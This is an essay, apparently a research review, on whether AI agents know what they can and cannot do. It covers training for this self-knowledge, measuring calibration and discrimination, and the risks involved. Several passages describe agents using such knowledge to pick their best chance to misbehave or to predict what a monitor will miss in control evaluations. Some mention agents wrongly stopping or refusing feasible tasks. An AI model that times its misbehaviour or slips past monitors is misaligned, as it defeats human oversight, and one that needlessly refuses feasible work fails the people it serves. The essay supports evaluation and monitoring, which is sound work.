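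Overconfidence is a weak safeguard because a user can correct for it with a modest record of the agent's past results. The agent might also correct for it, using results it has seen during a session or published research in its training data about overconfident models. Poor discrimination between tasks the agent can and cannot do is harder to get around, so if agents' knowledge of their own capabilities becomes dangerous, it will probably be because discrimination has improved.

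### Whether developers should train for it

Developers already train models to do part of this. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This teaches a model to recognise faults in a task more than its own limits, so it probably helps an agent looking for its best chance to misbehave less than knowing those limits would. Chen and colleagues also want developers to improve how agents respond to obstacles, but their customer-service results are a reason to reward useful work as well as stopping.

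Blandfort and Pawar give a practical reason for doubt. They trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which made the models better at predicting those behaviours. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement also didn't extend broadly to other behaviours.

This may be less of a problem for ability. Damani and colleagues trained a model's estimates and answers together, so the estimates could change as its accuracy changed. Blandfort and Pawar's records, by contrast, were fixed beforehand.

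Another option is to keep the knowledge outside the agent. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the software around the agent checked the state of the task and issued the formal stop itself, correctly stopping 53 of the 64 impossible tasks. The count doesn't show how often the software would wrongly stop feasible tasks. They gave the agent no credit for these stops, which makes sense in a test of self-awareness, but a customer may not care which part of the system stopped the work. A separate program could also compare each new repair with the agent's past results and decide whether to hand it over. This would give customers some of the benefit without teaching the agent more about itself, although a malicious customer could use such a program too.

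Agents may also learn what they can and cannot do without developers aiming for it. Training that penalizes failures and rewards asking for help encourages this self-knowledge, and developers have commercial reasons to train that way. Preventing it could leave agents worse at avoiding serious mistakes. The arguments against self-knowledge therefore seem to support watching for improvements in it, and tightening monitoring when they come, more than keeping agents ignorant. Barkan and colleagues recommend continued evaluation.

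### What to measure as models improve

An agent's success rate is a poor substitute for these evaluations. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that success rates closely tracked self-awareness only on tasks that always required outside tools. When a model could answer from its own knowledge, it could score well while making unnecessary tool calls. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures calibration and discrimination separately, and discrimination is the more useful measure for a customer setting a cut-off for human review.

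Even a good measure of discrimination can miss differences that matter for risk. When a single failure would end everything, a cautious agent acts only on its most confident estimates, so errors in its other estimates hardly matter. An agent accepting contracts also has to judge the doubtful cases correctly. Barkan and colleagues found that trends in one of their risk calculations didn't necessarily appear in the others, and they gave this difference between situations as the explanation. An evaluator should therefore report how often an agent is right at several levels of stated confidence.

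To separate self-knowledge from ability, Barkan and colleagues reweighted the Python tasks so that every model solved the same share. Newer and more capable models then showed no greater self-knowledge in eight of nine comparisons. The nine comparisons covered three model families and three kinds of risk.

Chen and colleagues also check whether agents use what they know. They pair impossible tasks with feasible ones, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. When given a neutral request to reconsider on customer-service tasks, agents corrected 58% of their wrong judgements about whether a task was feasible and abandoned only 2.5% of their correct ones.

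To study harmful uses of self-knowledge, Barkan and colleagues propose asking agents to predict their success on tasks from control evaluations, which test whether an AI can get hidden misbehaviour past a monitor. An agent might be bad at predicting which of its code fixes will work but good at predicting what a monitor will miss, so results from ordinary programming tasks can't rule out that danger.
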